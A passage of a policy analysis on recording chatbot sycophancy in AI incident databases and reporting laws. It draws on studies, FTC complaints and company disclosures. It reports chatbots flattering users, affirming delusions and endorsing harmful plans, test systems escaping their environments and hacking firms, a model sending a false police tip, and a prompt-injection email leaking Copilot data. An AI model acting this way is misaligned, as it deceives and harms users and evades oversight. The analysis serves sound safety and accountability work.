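H.R. 9333 would set up a voluntary programme instead. NIST would consult CISA, collect reports of AI flaws and support a national database, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*. The bill's definition of a flaw is unusually broad. It covers conditions or behaviours that can violate safety or security policies or have other undesirable effects, even without malicious intent, according to Quiver Quantitative's *H.R. 9333*.

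Any of these bills that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Democrats won control of both chambers in November, and Lau and colleagues list AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents among the subjects the party plans to investigate.

### The three cases under each definition

The table applies the definitions to the cases of the man who died, the woman who recovered and the millions of users. The legal entries are based on the wording of the rules, which a regulator or court could interpret differently.

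| Definition | Death after months of validation | Stopped medication, fell ill, recovered | Millions slightly over-affirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID incident | Yes | Yes | No, though a study of the pattern could enter as an "issue" |
| OECD incident | Yes | Yes | Unlikely; possibly a hazard |
| AIAAIC incident | Yes, once public | Probably, once public | No |
| EU Article 73 | Only if the chatbot is high-risk | Only if the chatbot is high-risk and the harm to health was serious | Almost certainly not |
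| EU Article 55 | Yes, if the chatbot's model has systemic risk | The same, if the harm to health was serious | No |
| SB 53 and RAISE | No | No | No |
| Federal control incident | No | No | No |
| H.R. 9333 flaw (proposed) | Probably | Probably | Probably |

The two EU rules also depend on what the company knows. A provider can't report a death it has never heard of, and the 15-day limit starts only when the provider or the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident. In an example Hoefer gives from Anthropic's testing, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, but Anthropic didn't detect it until late September and notified the police in early October. A 15-day limit would have done little to shorten the two months before detection. The delay could be much longer with sycophancy, because the company may not hear about a conversation until a family finds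 it on a dead relative's phone.

### Why harm to millions disappears

All the incident definitions are based on an event, and most also involve a victim. Neither is present when users receive slightly too much praise. The AIID's guide classifies an aggregate study that reports a pattern without identifying individual events as an issue rather than an incident. The guide also warns editors against using scale as a substitute for harm. That warning concerns service outages, where it makes sense because a thousand people who can't log in for an hour are each only slightly annoyed.

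A small effect on many people can seriously harm some of them. Suppose 10 million people consult a chatbot about a risky decision, such as putting their savings into a business, and 1% of them, or 100,000 people, would have made a ruinous choice anyway. If flattery raises the share to 1.01%, another 1,000 people make a ruinous choice.

But there are now 101,000 ruined people, and the chatbot made the difference for only about one in a hundred of them. If an editor asked of any one case whether the harm would probably have happened without the chatbot, the answer would be yes. An editor using this test would therefore reject all 101,000 cases, including the 1,000 in which the chatbot caused the harm.

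The GPT-4o update of April 2025 involved a known system and known dates, so it might pass the AIID's test for a specific event, but an editor would still need a documented harm. The AIAAIC Repository includes controversies in its name, so the public dispute over the update might be enough for an entry there. Less obvious sycophancy is unlikely to cause such a dispute.

The EU's two-day deadline for reporting a widespread infringement looks more promising, because the Act defines the term by harm to the collective interests of people in several countries. But the infringement must also break EU law that protects individuals, which a slightly too encouraging chatbot may not do, and Article 73 would apply only if the chatbot were high-risk. State attorneys general in the United States have written to AI companies about sycophantic outputs, but their letters do not create a duty to report them.

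### Counting one fault that affects many people

Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether to count one incident or many when one model harms many people or fails in the same way in many products. Either choice can mislead. If a database opened a record for every user of a sycophantic update, those records would far outnumber all others, and companies with more users would look worse even if their models were better. A single record for the whole update would make a fault that reached millions look no bigger than one clinic's error.

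The AIID has rules that could help. It calls a second event a variant when it involves the same system, similar causes and similar harms. For coordinated campaigns, such as a wave of deepfake fraud, editors may keep one record for the whole campaign and separate records for particular events within it. An event gets its own record only if it is independently documented and useful to someone searching the database, so editors don't open one for every post.

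A database could treat a sycophantic update in much the same way. It would keep one record for the fault, a separate, linked record for each documented harm, such as the woman's illness, and an estimate of how many people used the faulty version, if the company disclosed one. The database might then list one fault, two alleged harms and several million people exposed. These numbers would need to stay separate, because an engineer needs the first to know that there is one thing to fix, and a regulator needs the other two to judge how urgent it is.

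### Recording a flaw before it harms anyone

Computer security already has a system for recording faults in this way. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which the non-profit MITRE has run since 1999, gives each publicly known software vulnerability its own number. Typically, someone who finds a vulnerability reports it privately to the software's maker. The maker or another authorised organisation assigns a number, the maker prepares a fix, and the details become public.

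CVE-2021-44228, published in December 2021, identifies a flaw in Log4j, a component that many programs use to keep logs. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to log a short piece of text. Administrators could look up the number, check whether they ran an affected version, and install the fix. The flaw would have qualified for a number even if nobody had exploited it. CISA keeps a separate catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited, and it uses the same CVE numbers.

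*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) explains that CVE partly inspired the AI Incident Database (AIID), which lists incidents rather than vulnerabilities. The AIID has a separate category, "issues", for harms that have not yet occurred or that nobody has detected. One of its examples is research showing that small changes to a street sign can fool image-recognition software. An issue enters the database as a report, such as an article or a paper, without its own incident record. This helps people find research on a danger, but it doesn't give a fault in a particular version of a product a single number that everyone can cite.

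Under AI flaw disclosure, a tester might run 200 conversations in which a user announces a plan to stop taking prescribed medication, and find that the new version of a chatbot praises the plan in 60 of them, compared with ten for the previous version. The tester would send the conversations to the company, give it time to respond, and then publish the record. H.R. 9333 would create a national collection of such records, although reporting would be voluntary.

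### Should a database link flaws to incidents?

The best reason to record both test results and reports of harm from sycophancy is that each supplies evidence the other lacks. A test can show that a model flatters people, but not that the flattery hurt anyone. A lawsuit describes a real injury, but it can rarely show whether the model usually behaves that way or the plaintiff's lawyer chose the worst excerpts from a long transcript. If a woman says she became ill after a model applauded her dangerous plan, her account is more believable when a flaw record shows that the same version applauded such a plan in 60 of 200 tests. Her illness also gives the company a reason to take the test result seriously.

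Linked records could also provide a timely warning. A database could have recorded the GPT-4o update as a flaw within a day or two, using test conversations that anyone could repeat, whereas an incident record would have required someone to be harmed first.

CVE is a limited precedent for sycophancy, however. The Log4j flaw that let strangers take over servers was unintended and did users no good, whereas some encouragement from a chatbot is arguably good for them. Every chatbot gives some encouragement, so without a threshold every model would be listed as sycophantic, and the list wouldn't help anyone choose between them. A threshold would turn a matter of degree into a yes or no, and companies might train their models to land just below it.

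The fix also works differently. An administrator can update Log4j, but a chatbot's users can't repair it, and the company may change the model overnight without telling anyone, so a flaw record could be out of date before it appeared. Testers may also struggle to reproduce the flaw that matters most. They can repeat a question about medication 200 times in an afternoon, but the man's delusions grew over months of conversations that depended on everything he had said before.

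The most serious objection to linking a death to a known flaw is that readers will tend to assume the flaw caused the death. The AIID's guide for editors warns that a link between related incidents doesn't prove a common cause, but most readers won't see that warning.

These are good reasons to design the link carefully, but they don't outweigh the benefits. Without flaw records, a database would contain almost no information about the millions of users whom models affirm too much. The database could require every record of a sycophancy flaw to include a repeatable test, with results for at least one other model, so that readers can see how much worse the reported model is. Each link could also state its evidence, such as "same version, similar conversation", which a reader can check and which makes no claim about cause.

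### How wide the scope should be

The case for a wide scope is that nobody knows in advance which small failures matter. Sidhu and colleagues cite researchers who want companies to report every incident, however minor, and near misses too. They also describe the argument that some harms look insignificant individually and become severe only in aggregate, which applies unusually well to sycophancy. If a regulator collects reports only of deaths, it will not learn of such a harm until someone dies.

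The case against accepting complaints about flattering answers is the amount of work they would create. OpenAI says that more than a billion people regularly use its products. If one in a million of them complained each week, a database would receive about 1,000 reports a week. By comparison, the AIID added 148 records in three months of 2026. Many of the complaints would be about deserved praise, and editors busy rejecting them would have less time for cases like that of the woman who stopped her medication. Mandatory reporting adds more work, because a company facing fines may report everything and leave the authority to find the cases that matter.

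Atherton and McGregor ask editors not to set the threshold so high that only severe injury qualifies, or so low that every defect counts as an incident. This is sensible, but they treat scope as a single setting, when a voluntary database and a legal duty to report can reasonably have different ones. A voluntary database can accept flaws, near misses and minor harms because its editors can leave a weak report unpublished with little consequence for anyone. A legal duty has to be narrow enough for companies to know when they have broken it.

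For sycophancy, a legal duty to report would also work better if it applied to faults in a model instead of individual conversations. The law could require a company to report when its own tests show that an update has made a model markedly more sycophantic than the previous version. The company would then file one report about the update, and nobody would have to decide which of several million pleasant conversations counted as incidents. The law would also have to require the tests, because OpenAI had no deployment test that tracked sycophancy in April 2025 and so would not have had to file a report under this rule.

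## Getting users, companies and others to report

In March 2025 a mother in Utah complained to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, that ChatGPT was advising her son not to take his prescribed medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous. She wanted help stopping it and couldn't find a contact number for OpenAI. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* reproduces her complaint and seven others.

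A mother filed the complaint about her son's conversations with the model. A doctor treating him, a researcher testing the same model or an OpenAI employee might each have known something she didn't. All three would also have had reasons to keep quiet, and the people running a database have to address each group's reasons separately to get their reports.

### How users judge flattering answers

Users should be best placed to report sycophancy because they see the whole conversation, but they tend to like being flattered and so may not report it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often chatbots side with users and what users think of it.

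The researchers first tested 11 models, four of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and seven open-weight models (which anyone can download) from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. They used another language model to judge whether each answer explicitly endorsed what the user had done or proposed to do. Among the answers that took a clear position, they then calculated the share that endorsed the user. The prompts came in three sets:

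- For 3,027 general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The models' rate was 48% higher on average.
- For 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the forum's verdict was always that they had. The models endorsed the user in 51% of cases.
- For 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the models endorsed the action in 47% of cases.

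One Reddit user had left rubbish hanging on a tree branch in a park with no bins. According to WTOP, ChatGPT blamed the park and called the user "commendable" for looking for a bin. A person on Reddit explained that the park had no bins because visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home.

Cheng and colleagues summarise these results by saying that the models affirmed users 49% more often than humans did. That figure appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, which would make it a gap in percentage points. It can't be a relative increase for the Reddit posts, because the researchers chose only posts where the human verdict went against the user, so the human rate was zero. They got similar results when they replaced Reddit's verdicts with judgements from paid online workers.

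They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes in which Reddit commenters had blamed the user but GPT-4o had not. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed or criticised the user's behaviour. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot set up to be either sycophantic or not.

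In the live chats, people who got the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than the others did, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where people rated themselves 43% to 62% more in the right and were 21% to 28% less willing to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. These judgements did not differ significantly by whether the reply sounded warm or neutral, or by whether participants thought a human had written it.

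The participants nevertheless preferred the sycophantic replies. They rated these replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, had more trust in the chatbot that gave them, and were about 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Many described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

The study measured only what people intended to do after a single exchange, not whether they later apologised, and the participants were all in the US. It also had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Companies have released newer models since, so the endorsement rates may be out of date. But there is less reason to expect the preference for approval to change with the next model, because it is a finding about people.

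Because of this preference, complaints can rise while harm falls. If an update made a chatbot more candid about business plans, some users would complain that it had become negative, while users it had talked out of a ruinous loan might never know what they had avoided. Complaints could also fall while harm rises, as OpenAI might have found in April 2025, when users who tried its sycophantic update liked it.

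The FTC's files contain complaints of this kind. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* quotes two people who were upset about losing GPT-4o. One said its successor had "significantly degraded in empathy". The other reported shaking uncontrollably and being unable to eat. Their distress may well have been real, but neither complaint shows that GPT-4o had flattered them. A database that simply counted such complaints against the newer model would give OpenAI a reason to make it more flattering.

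### What people told the FTC

The magazine WIRED asked the FTC for complaints that mentioned ChatGPT and received 200, filed between November 2022 and August 2025, according to a summary in Mischa Dohler's *AI chatbots trigger psychological risks*. WIRED found that seven of them alleged severe delusions, paranoia or spiritual crises.

Seven complaints in almost three years is very few for a product as widely used as ChatGPT. The Pulitzer Center reports an OpenAI estimate from October 2025 that 560,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI called the estimate uncertain, and many of those people may already have been ill when they started using ChatGPT. But if ChatGPT had made matters worse for only one in a thousand of them, that would be 560 people in one week.

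Two other news organisations obtained separate sets of complaints. Gizmodo's request covered about a year and produced 93 complaints about ChatGPT, many about ordinary matters such as cancelling a subscription. FedScoop obtained about 200 complaints about several companies, including xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the similarity between its total and WIRED's is a coincidence. Some complaints may appear in more than one set, so adding the totals could count them twice.

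Of the eight complaints that Gizmodo published, six came from users writing about themselves, one from the mother in Utah and one from someone who claimed to be an independent AI researcher. A user in Florida complained only after "eventually" realising that an intense spiritual experience was synthetic. A user in North Carolina accused OpenAI of stealing their "soulprint", which suggests that some of the beliefs had outlasted the conversations. Someone who still believed everything the chatbot had told them, and was happy about it, would have had no reason to complain.

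None of the eight complaints includes the full conversation, and most don't identify the model version. An editor therefore couldn't tell whether ChatGPT had introduced a delusion, agreed with one, or repeatedly tried to correct one before agreeing. The FTC removed the names before releasing the complaints, so Gizmodo couldn't verify the complaints.

The most precise complaint, from Washington state, gives a date, a model, a duration of 57 minutes and a count of 71 exchanges in which ChatGPT assured the user that they were not hallucinating, before it withdrew those assurances. But the complaint ends with a description of it as testimony "from within the system itself", which suggests that the user had ChatGPT write at least part of it. If so, the complaint may itself contain the kind of excessive validation it reports.

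### Making it easier for users

A database could get better reports than these by letting users attach the conversation and asking them for their prompt, the chatbot's reply and what they did next. Ideally, the chatbot's app would have a button that sent the conversation and the model version to an outside database, but only the company can add one. Until it does, users could export the conversation themselves.

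Many people would hesitate to submit their conversations, because those about medication or a marriage are among the most private things a person writes. Independent Australia cites a survey in which only 4% of Australians trusted AI companies to use personal information responsibly. An independent database may earn more trust than a company, but it should still let people delete passages before they submit.

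Users see a report button beside an answer when they are most pleased with it, and they may recognise the harm only months later. By then some of them are talking to each other. A man quoted by Futurism felt "super isolated" after a delusional episode until he found someone on Reddit who had been through the same thing. In May 2025 the OECD's automated monitor created an entry, *ChatGPT-Induced Religious Psychosis Sparks Mental Health Concerns*, from coverage of Reddit testimonies and a *Rolling Stone* feature. People had been willing to describe what happened to them, but the monitor picked up their accounts only through the press. A database could ask support groups to share its form, and should accept reports about events from a year ago.

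The database should also reply to people who report, as NASA does. The FTC uses complaints to decide what to investigate but doesn't answer each one.

### What relatives and clinicians notice

People outside a conversation with a chatbot can sometimes notice problems that the user can't. 404 Media's *How to Talk to Someone Experiencing 'AI Psychosis'* describes a man called David who offered to look at a programming project that a friend had posted online. The code made no sense, and when it ran at all, it did nothing. David could tell that something was wrong without reading his friend's chats, but he would have needed them to know what the chatbot had contributed.

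Relatives usually see the chats only if they share a device, as in Utah, or after a death. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. PolitiFact quotes a 384-word reply from the court records in which ChatGPT told him that his brother had met only "the version of you you let him see". The reply is much better evidence than an FTC complaint, but the family took it to a court, which can award damages and order OpenAI to hand over documents. A database can do neither, and a lawyer may well advise the family not to talk to one while the case is open.

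Relatives of a living adult could end the relationship by reading that person's messages and reporting them to strangers. A database could make reporting easier by accepting reports without a transcript, asking relatives to separate what they saw from what they were told, and keeping those reports unpublished until there is better evidence.

Clinicians see the injury but often learn about the chatbot from someone else. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that in some cases relatives mentioned that a patient had used AI to develop a theory before losing touch with reality. He also listed other triggers for psychosis, including drugs, trauma, fever and lack of sleep. A careful doctor may therefore feel unable to blame a chatbot, and medical confidentiality is another reason not to report the case.

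A doctor in the US can report a suspected drug reaction to the Food and Drug Administration without proving that the drug caused it. A similar reporting form for chatbots could ask about the diagnosis, other possible triggers and how the doctor learned that the patient used a chatbot. Doctors would also have to start asking patients whether they discuss their health with a chatbot.

### What researchers and employees know

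Researchers can compare products in a way that users and doctors can't. Cheng and colleagues, for example, gave the same posts to 11 models. But academic publishing is slow compared with product updates. The GPT-4o update lasted four days, whereas Cheng and colleagues released a first version of their paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, in October 2025, and *Science* published the final one five months later.

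A researcher who finds that a new model flatters people may want to hold the result back for a paper. A database could encourage earlier reporting by publishing a short flaw record with the researcher's name and a date, which would establish who found the flaw first. Researchers may also fear that the company will close their accounts for deliberately provoking bad answers. Companies could remove this fear with a safe harbour, a written promise not to suspend or sue testers who follow stated rules.

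Employees know the most, because they can see internal test results, users' ratings and the exact date a model changed. They also take the greatest risk by reporting, which may break a confidentiality agreement and get them fired. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act, but a chatbot's excessive praise for business plans would rarely qualify as either.

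A confidential channel like NASA's could help, though hiding the source would be harder than in aviation. Perhaps a dozen people test a particular model before its release, compared with the thousands of pilots who fly similar approaches, so a description of the test could identify the tester to any colleague. An editor might have to wait until testers at several companies had described similar problems before publishing a single account of them.

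### Why companies keep incidents to themselves

Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database hoping that companies and governments would also collect and share incidents. After eight years, this has mostly not happened. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) attributes this to liability law. Someone who sues for damages must show a harm, and an incident record describes one. The plaintiff can also demand internal documents, a process called discovery, so a frank account of what went wrong could become evidence against the company that wrote it.

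McGregor thinks this danger is growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. Character.AI had settled a case over a teenager's suicide, and OpenAI faced a growing number of product liability suits. Hoefer likewise points out that a good report includes the information a plaintiff would want, such as when the company discovered the failure, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short.

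McGregor advises companies to collect incident reports internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. He advises governments to start with security incidents. Governments have long collected reports of software vulnerabilities, and most people accept that this helps both companies and the public. Collecting evidence of harm to consumers creates more political opposition, because it may expose powerful companies to lawsuits.

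His advice is realistic, but it would do little for a public record of sycophancy. Lawyers who turn an incident into an engineering requirement may improve one company's chatbot without anyone else learning of the fault. A government that starts with security would reach sycophancy late, if ever. Companies' existing arrangements have the same gap. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities related to national security and public safety. How the agreement works in practice is unclear.

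Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, argues instead in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that a well-designed reporting system reduces legal risk. A company in court has to show that it acted reasonably, and one that shared incidents, learned from other companies' reports and fixed its product has documents to prove it. In the same article, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that reporting could invite lawsuits and that broad requirements could produce a lot of useless information.

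Jeanmarie and McGregor could each be right about different companies. Suppose testers warn that an update flatters users who describe delusions. If the company delays the release and fixes the model, a record of the warning helps it in court. If it releases the update anyway and a user dies, the same record may be the most damaging evidence against it. Executives have to decide whether to keep such records before they know how the company will respond to a warning, and a cautious lawyer will plan for the case in which it ignores one and a user dies.

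### What companies disclosed in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI system it was testing had broken out of its test environment and hacked another technology firm. Just over a week later, Anthropic disclosed that systems it was testing had hacked three outside companies earlier in the year without being noticed, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other* (2026). The timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure may have encouraged Anthropic to look harder for incidents or to disclose them sooner.

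In October Anthropic published another report, which included the visa applications and the false tip to the Philadelphia police. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* adds that Anthropic briefed the White House, notified the agencies involved and restricted some of its models' internet access during testing. Anthropic did not name the outside organisations, at the request of some of them, and judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

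These disclosures fit McGregor's view that security is the easiest place to start. They fit his view of liability less well, because a firm could sue a company that admits to hacking it. The companies likely disclosed these events because they could not have kept them secret for long. The hacked firms had their own logs, and the Philadelphia police issued a press release. When a chatbot flatters someone, usually only the company and the user have a copy of the conversation, and the user isn't looking for a fault.

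Some evidence also supports Jeanmarie, although it does not come from a court. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, released a follow-up letter asking Anthropic again whether anyone had noticed unusual activity before 23 July, which its first reply had not answered. The letter contrasts this with OpenAI's full technical report, published in August. Anthropic's disclosure led to more questions, but a fuller one might have prevented some of them. How a jury would treat either company's candour is still unknown.

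OpenAI's explanation of the 2025 GPT-4o update remains the nearest thing to a voluntary disclosure about sycophancy, but users had already posted many screenshots on social media by the time OpenAI published it.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Whom it could persuade | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality: the database knows who reported but doesn't publish it | Clinicians, employees, companies | Readers can't check the source |
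| Anonymity: the database never learns who reported | Employees who fear exposure | Editors can't ask questions, and false reports are harder to spot |
| Legal protection: the law limits how others can use a report or punish the reporter | Employees, companies | Injured people may lose evidence |
| Compulsion: the law requires a report | Companies | Companies may disclose as little as the law allows |

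Confidentiality is the easiest of these to start with, because it needs no new law. MITRE, which runs the CVE list, launched an AI incident sharing scheme in 2024 with more than 15 companies. Anyone can submit an incident, and MITRE then considers the submitter's organisation for membership of a trusted group that receives anonymised data about other incidents. Access to these data gives companies a reason to report. But the scheme grew out of work on attacks and security, and its public value is limited because the data go to the group.

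Fully anonymous reporting works badly for sycophancy because editors nearly always need to ask what the user wrote first, or which version a tester used, which they can't do if they don't know who sent the report. Like ASRS, a database could keep employees' and clinicians' contact details only until its editors had finished with a report. It would then have no names to hand over if a court later asked for them.

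Legal protection would do most to answer McGregor's objection, but it has to be narrow. A law could keep a company's incident report out of lawsuits while leaving the underlying conversations, test results and emails available to the people suing. The US already treats the NTSB's accident reports roughly this way. Without that limit, a company could put its most damaging evidence into a protected report and keep it from a family like the Raines. A company that first hid the problem should also lose the protection. Independent Australia suggests a similar distinction between responsible reporting and concealment, with full confidential reports for regulators and summaries for the public.

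Mandatory reporting works best when someone can tell that a company hasn't reported an incident. UA.News reports in *US requires AI companies to report incidents* that the White House's October demand that developers disclose incidents specified no penalty and no way to monitor compliance. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that voluntary channels suit near misses better and that broad legal duties may discourage companies from sharing early warnings. The Forum has a stake in the question because its members would have to comply with those duties, but aviation also relies on voluntary reports for most near misses.

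Regulators can compel companies to provide information without waiting for incidents to reach them. In September 2025 the FTC wrote to companies including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies to ask how they evaluated the safety of chatbots that act as companions, Fortune (2025) reported. The FTC could ask the same companies for what McGregor calls "incident analogues", the user complaints, bug reports and flagged flaws that they already collect under other names. If a company had received 5,000 messages about a chatbot encouraging delusions, the FTC could learn far more from those than from seven complaints, without asking users to fill in another form.

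## Choosing the fields of a record

An editor may never recover a conversation once the user has deleted it, or identify the model once the company has replaced it. A form that asks for the transcript and model version straight away could avoid the gaps in complaints to the FTC about ChatGPT. But each extra question makes a tired or distressed person more likely to give up, so a database's designers have to decide which answers are worth losing some reports for.

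### What the general templates ask

Several groups have drafted lists of questions to ask about AI incidents of every kind. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out 29 criteria for the OECD in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. They collected 88 candidates from four existing schemes, including the AI Incident Database and an OECD portal for product recalls. They kept ten that appeared in at least three of these and added 19 to fill gaps. In *AI Incidents*, Dixon and Frase (2025) proposed nine components for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

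The European Commission has published templates for companies that must report serious incidents under the AI Act. Sidhu and colleagues compared the Commission's approach with two others in July 2026 and then wrote their own template.

| | Perset and colleagues, for the OECD | Dixon and Frase, for CSET | European Commission | Sidhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Comparing incidents across countries | Mandatory reporting that supports research and policy | Telling an authority about a serious incident | Following one incident through several reports |
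| Dates | First known occurrence (optional) | Start and end | Start, end and detection | Start, end and detection, each marked known, estimated or unknown |
| System | Name and version (optional), task, level of autonomy | System card, model card, datasheet | EU database number, serial or batch number, software and firmware versions | Model name and version (required), how the organisation had set it up |
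| Cause | Six kinds of link between system and incident | Technical factors and other factors | What went wrong and the likely cause, with the root cause left to a final report | A list of suspected factors and a description |
| Harm | Seven types, five levels of severity, affected groups | The same seven types, seven severity factors | Mainly harm to users | Seven types, with separate counts of users and non-users |

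The OECD wants anyone to be able to report an incident, so Perset and colleagues made only seven criteria mandatory: a title, a description, the system's link to the incident, the reporter's details, supporting material, severity and type of harm. These are enough for many events. The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* describes scammers who used AI-generated images to pose as Brad Pitt and took €830,000 from a woman. An official can classify that fraud without knowing which model produced the images. But if someone reports that ChatGPT flattered them without giving a date or version, nobody can tell whether they were using the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

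CSET's components are designed for companies, which can easily attach the system card, model card and datasheet that describe a system, its model and its data. Users can't easily do this, and Dixon and Frase suggest a shorter form for the public that covers the incident, the system and the circumstances. The Commission's questions help an authority find a particular product on the market. A serial number works well for identifying a machine, but chatbots don't have serial numbers.

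The dates a record needs also depend on what the recipient has to do. The OECD can place an event on a timeline with one date, whereas an EU authority needs to know when the company detected the problem because the legal deadline depends on it. The Commission doesn't formally define the end date, and Sidhu and colleagues point out that it could mean the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. They define it as the day the system returned to normal functioning. This definition works for an outage, but a flattering chatbot may be functioning normally throughout, and a harm such as debt can last for years after the company changes the model. A sycophancy form should have separate fields for when the chatbot gave the reply and when the user noticed the harm.

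The Commission expects several reports from the same company, so its first questions about cause can be simple. The OECD can't count on hearing from a member of the public twice, so its form offers a list of possible links. The closest to sycophancy is "overreliance", when a user depends too much on a system, "disregarding proper oversight". The OECD's example is a doctor who accepts a wrong treatment from a diagnostic tool. It puts overreliance in the same category as intentional misuse.

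For sycophancy, that label implies that the user is at fault, even though the chatbot's praise may be why they relied on it. Reporters can select more than one link, so they could also choose "contributing factor", which the OECD treats as direct involvement by the system. An editor should usually record both.

The harm fields are more alike, and all the templates cover physical and financial harm. CSET's severity factors include how long the harm lasted, how many people were exposed and whether anyone can put it right, because policymakers have to decide what to deal with first. Sidhu and colleagues count non-users separately, which would help with a case like the Pittsburgh stalking, where the women allegedly threatened were not using ChatGPT. They also warn that a reporter may not know how many people a system has harmed, so that question is better left optional or asked later.

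### What investigators need to explain a failure

An AI agent carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or an email account. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what an investigator would need to explain why an agent failed. The evidence needed depends on whether the failure came from how the developer built the agent, from the task, tools and information it was working with, or from an error it made along the way, such as overlooking a crucial input.

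Ezell and colleagues' main example is an email with hidden instructions that could make Microsoft's Copilot leak data. From public accounts of the attack, they could not tell whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the instructions from a user's request or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, an investigator would need logs of the model's inputs and outputs, documentation of Microsoft's defences, and the model's reasoning trace, which is the working that some models write out before they answer.

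Flattery raises a similar question. A model may praise a bad business plan because it never identified the plan's weakness, or it may list the weakness in its reasoning trace and then leave it out of the answer. These faults probably need different fixes, but usually only the developer can see the trace. Ezell and colleagues also caution that the trace doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer.

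They divide the evidence between the incident report and the developer's own files. The report should include:

- the exact version of the model and of the system around it
- redacted logs
- settings that don't reveal anything sensitive, such as temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary
- the tools the agent could use and what they allowed it to do.

The developer should keep the complete logs, a record of what changed in each version, and a way for investigators to rerun the same version. Leaving these with the developer is sensible because it doesn't require publishing private conversations or trade secrets. But it relies on the developer's cooperation, which public databases usually have to work without.

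The Agent Incident Registry, which Kumar and colleagues published in September 2026, contains 487 records drawn from public sources. Each record needs a supporting quotation. Editors must also complete fields on how the failure happened, including how independently the agent was acting, what set off the failure and what safeguards were in place. If the source doesn't establish an answer, the editor marks the field as missing.

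Much of the information is missing. The sources for 390 records, or 80%, don't report how the safeguards performed, and the field for the agent's access to tools is "unknown" in all 487. A mandatory field can't supply facts that no one published, but it can stop readers from mistaking missing information for an answer. Kumar and colleagues tell their coders to record an unmentioned safeguard as unknown rather than absent, and they leave the emptiest fields out of their statistics. They disclose that their employer sells agent-security products. This could have influenced which events they collected, but it gives them no obvious reason to exaggerate how much information is missing.

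A sycophancy database could adopt the same rule to distinguish "the chatbot gave no warning" from "the reporter didn't mention a warning." Only the first is evidence against the chatbot.

### The fields that sycophancy needs

**Model version and date.** Ezell and colleagues want the exact version so that investigators can group incidents from the same system and recreate them. Users often can't see the version, but most can find or estimate the date of a conversation. If a ChatGPT user gives the date as 27 April 2025, an editor can infer that they probably had the sycophantic update, but can't be certain, because a company may give a new version to some users before others.

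**System instructions or persona.** The company that runs a chatbot can give it standing instructions that users never see. In May 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, a change to the instructions for xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A company could also tell a chatbot to be an upbeat coach, or a user could choose that persona. The chatbot's praise might then come from those instructions, and retraining the model might not be the best fix.

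**Memory setting.** Some chatbots can store details from earlier conversations. If one has stored that a user's last three manuscripts were rejected, it may respond more gently to the fourth, and a tester with a new account would not see the same reply. OpenAI suspected that better use of memory was one of several changes that combined to make GPT-4o sycophantic. This is only a hypothesis, but users can report whether memory was on by ticking one box.

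**Turns and days.** These fields record how long the conversation lasted. A turn is one message from the user and the chatbot's reply. A tester needs to know whether to reproduce a single flattering answer or three months of them, because they are different problems. If most reports of chatbots reinforcing delusions come from conversations of several hundred turns, a company that tests only single questions is probably missing the problem.

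**The user's stated belief or wish.** An editor can't tell whether "What a wonderful idea" is sycophantic without knowing the idea and what the user asked for. Encouragement is appropriate for a user who wants a pep talk the night before a marathon, but a user who asks whether to run it on a broken ankle should be told no.

A record should include the exact words of the chatbot's reply, because people may remember a qualified answer as a simple one. "It told me to quit my job" could be a fair summary, or the chatbot may have written that quitting might be reasonable with a year's savings in the bank.

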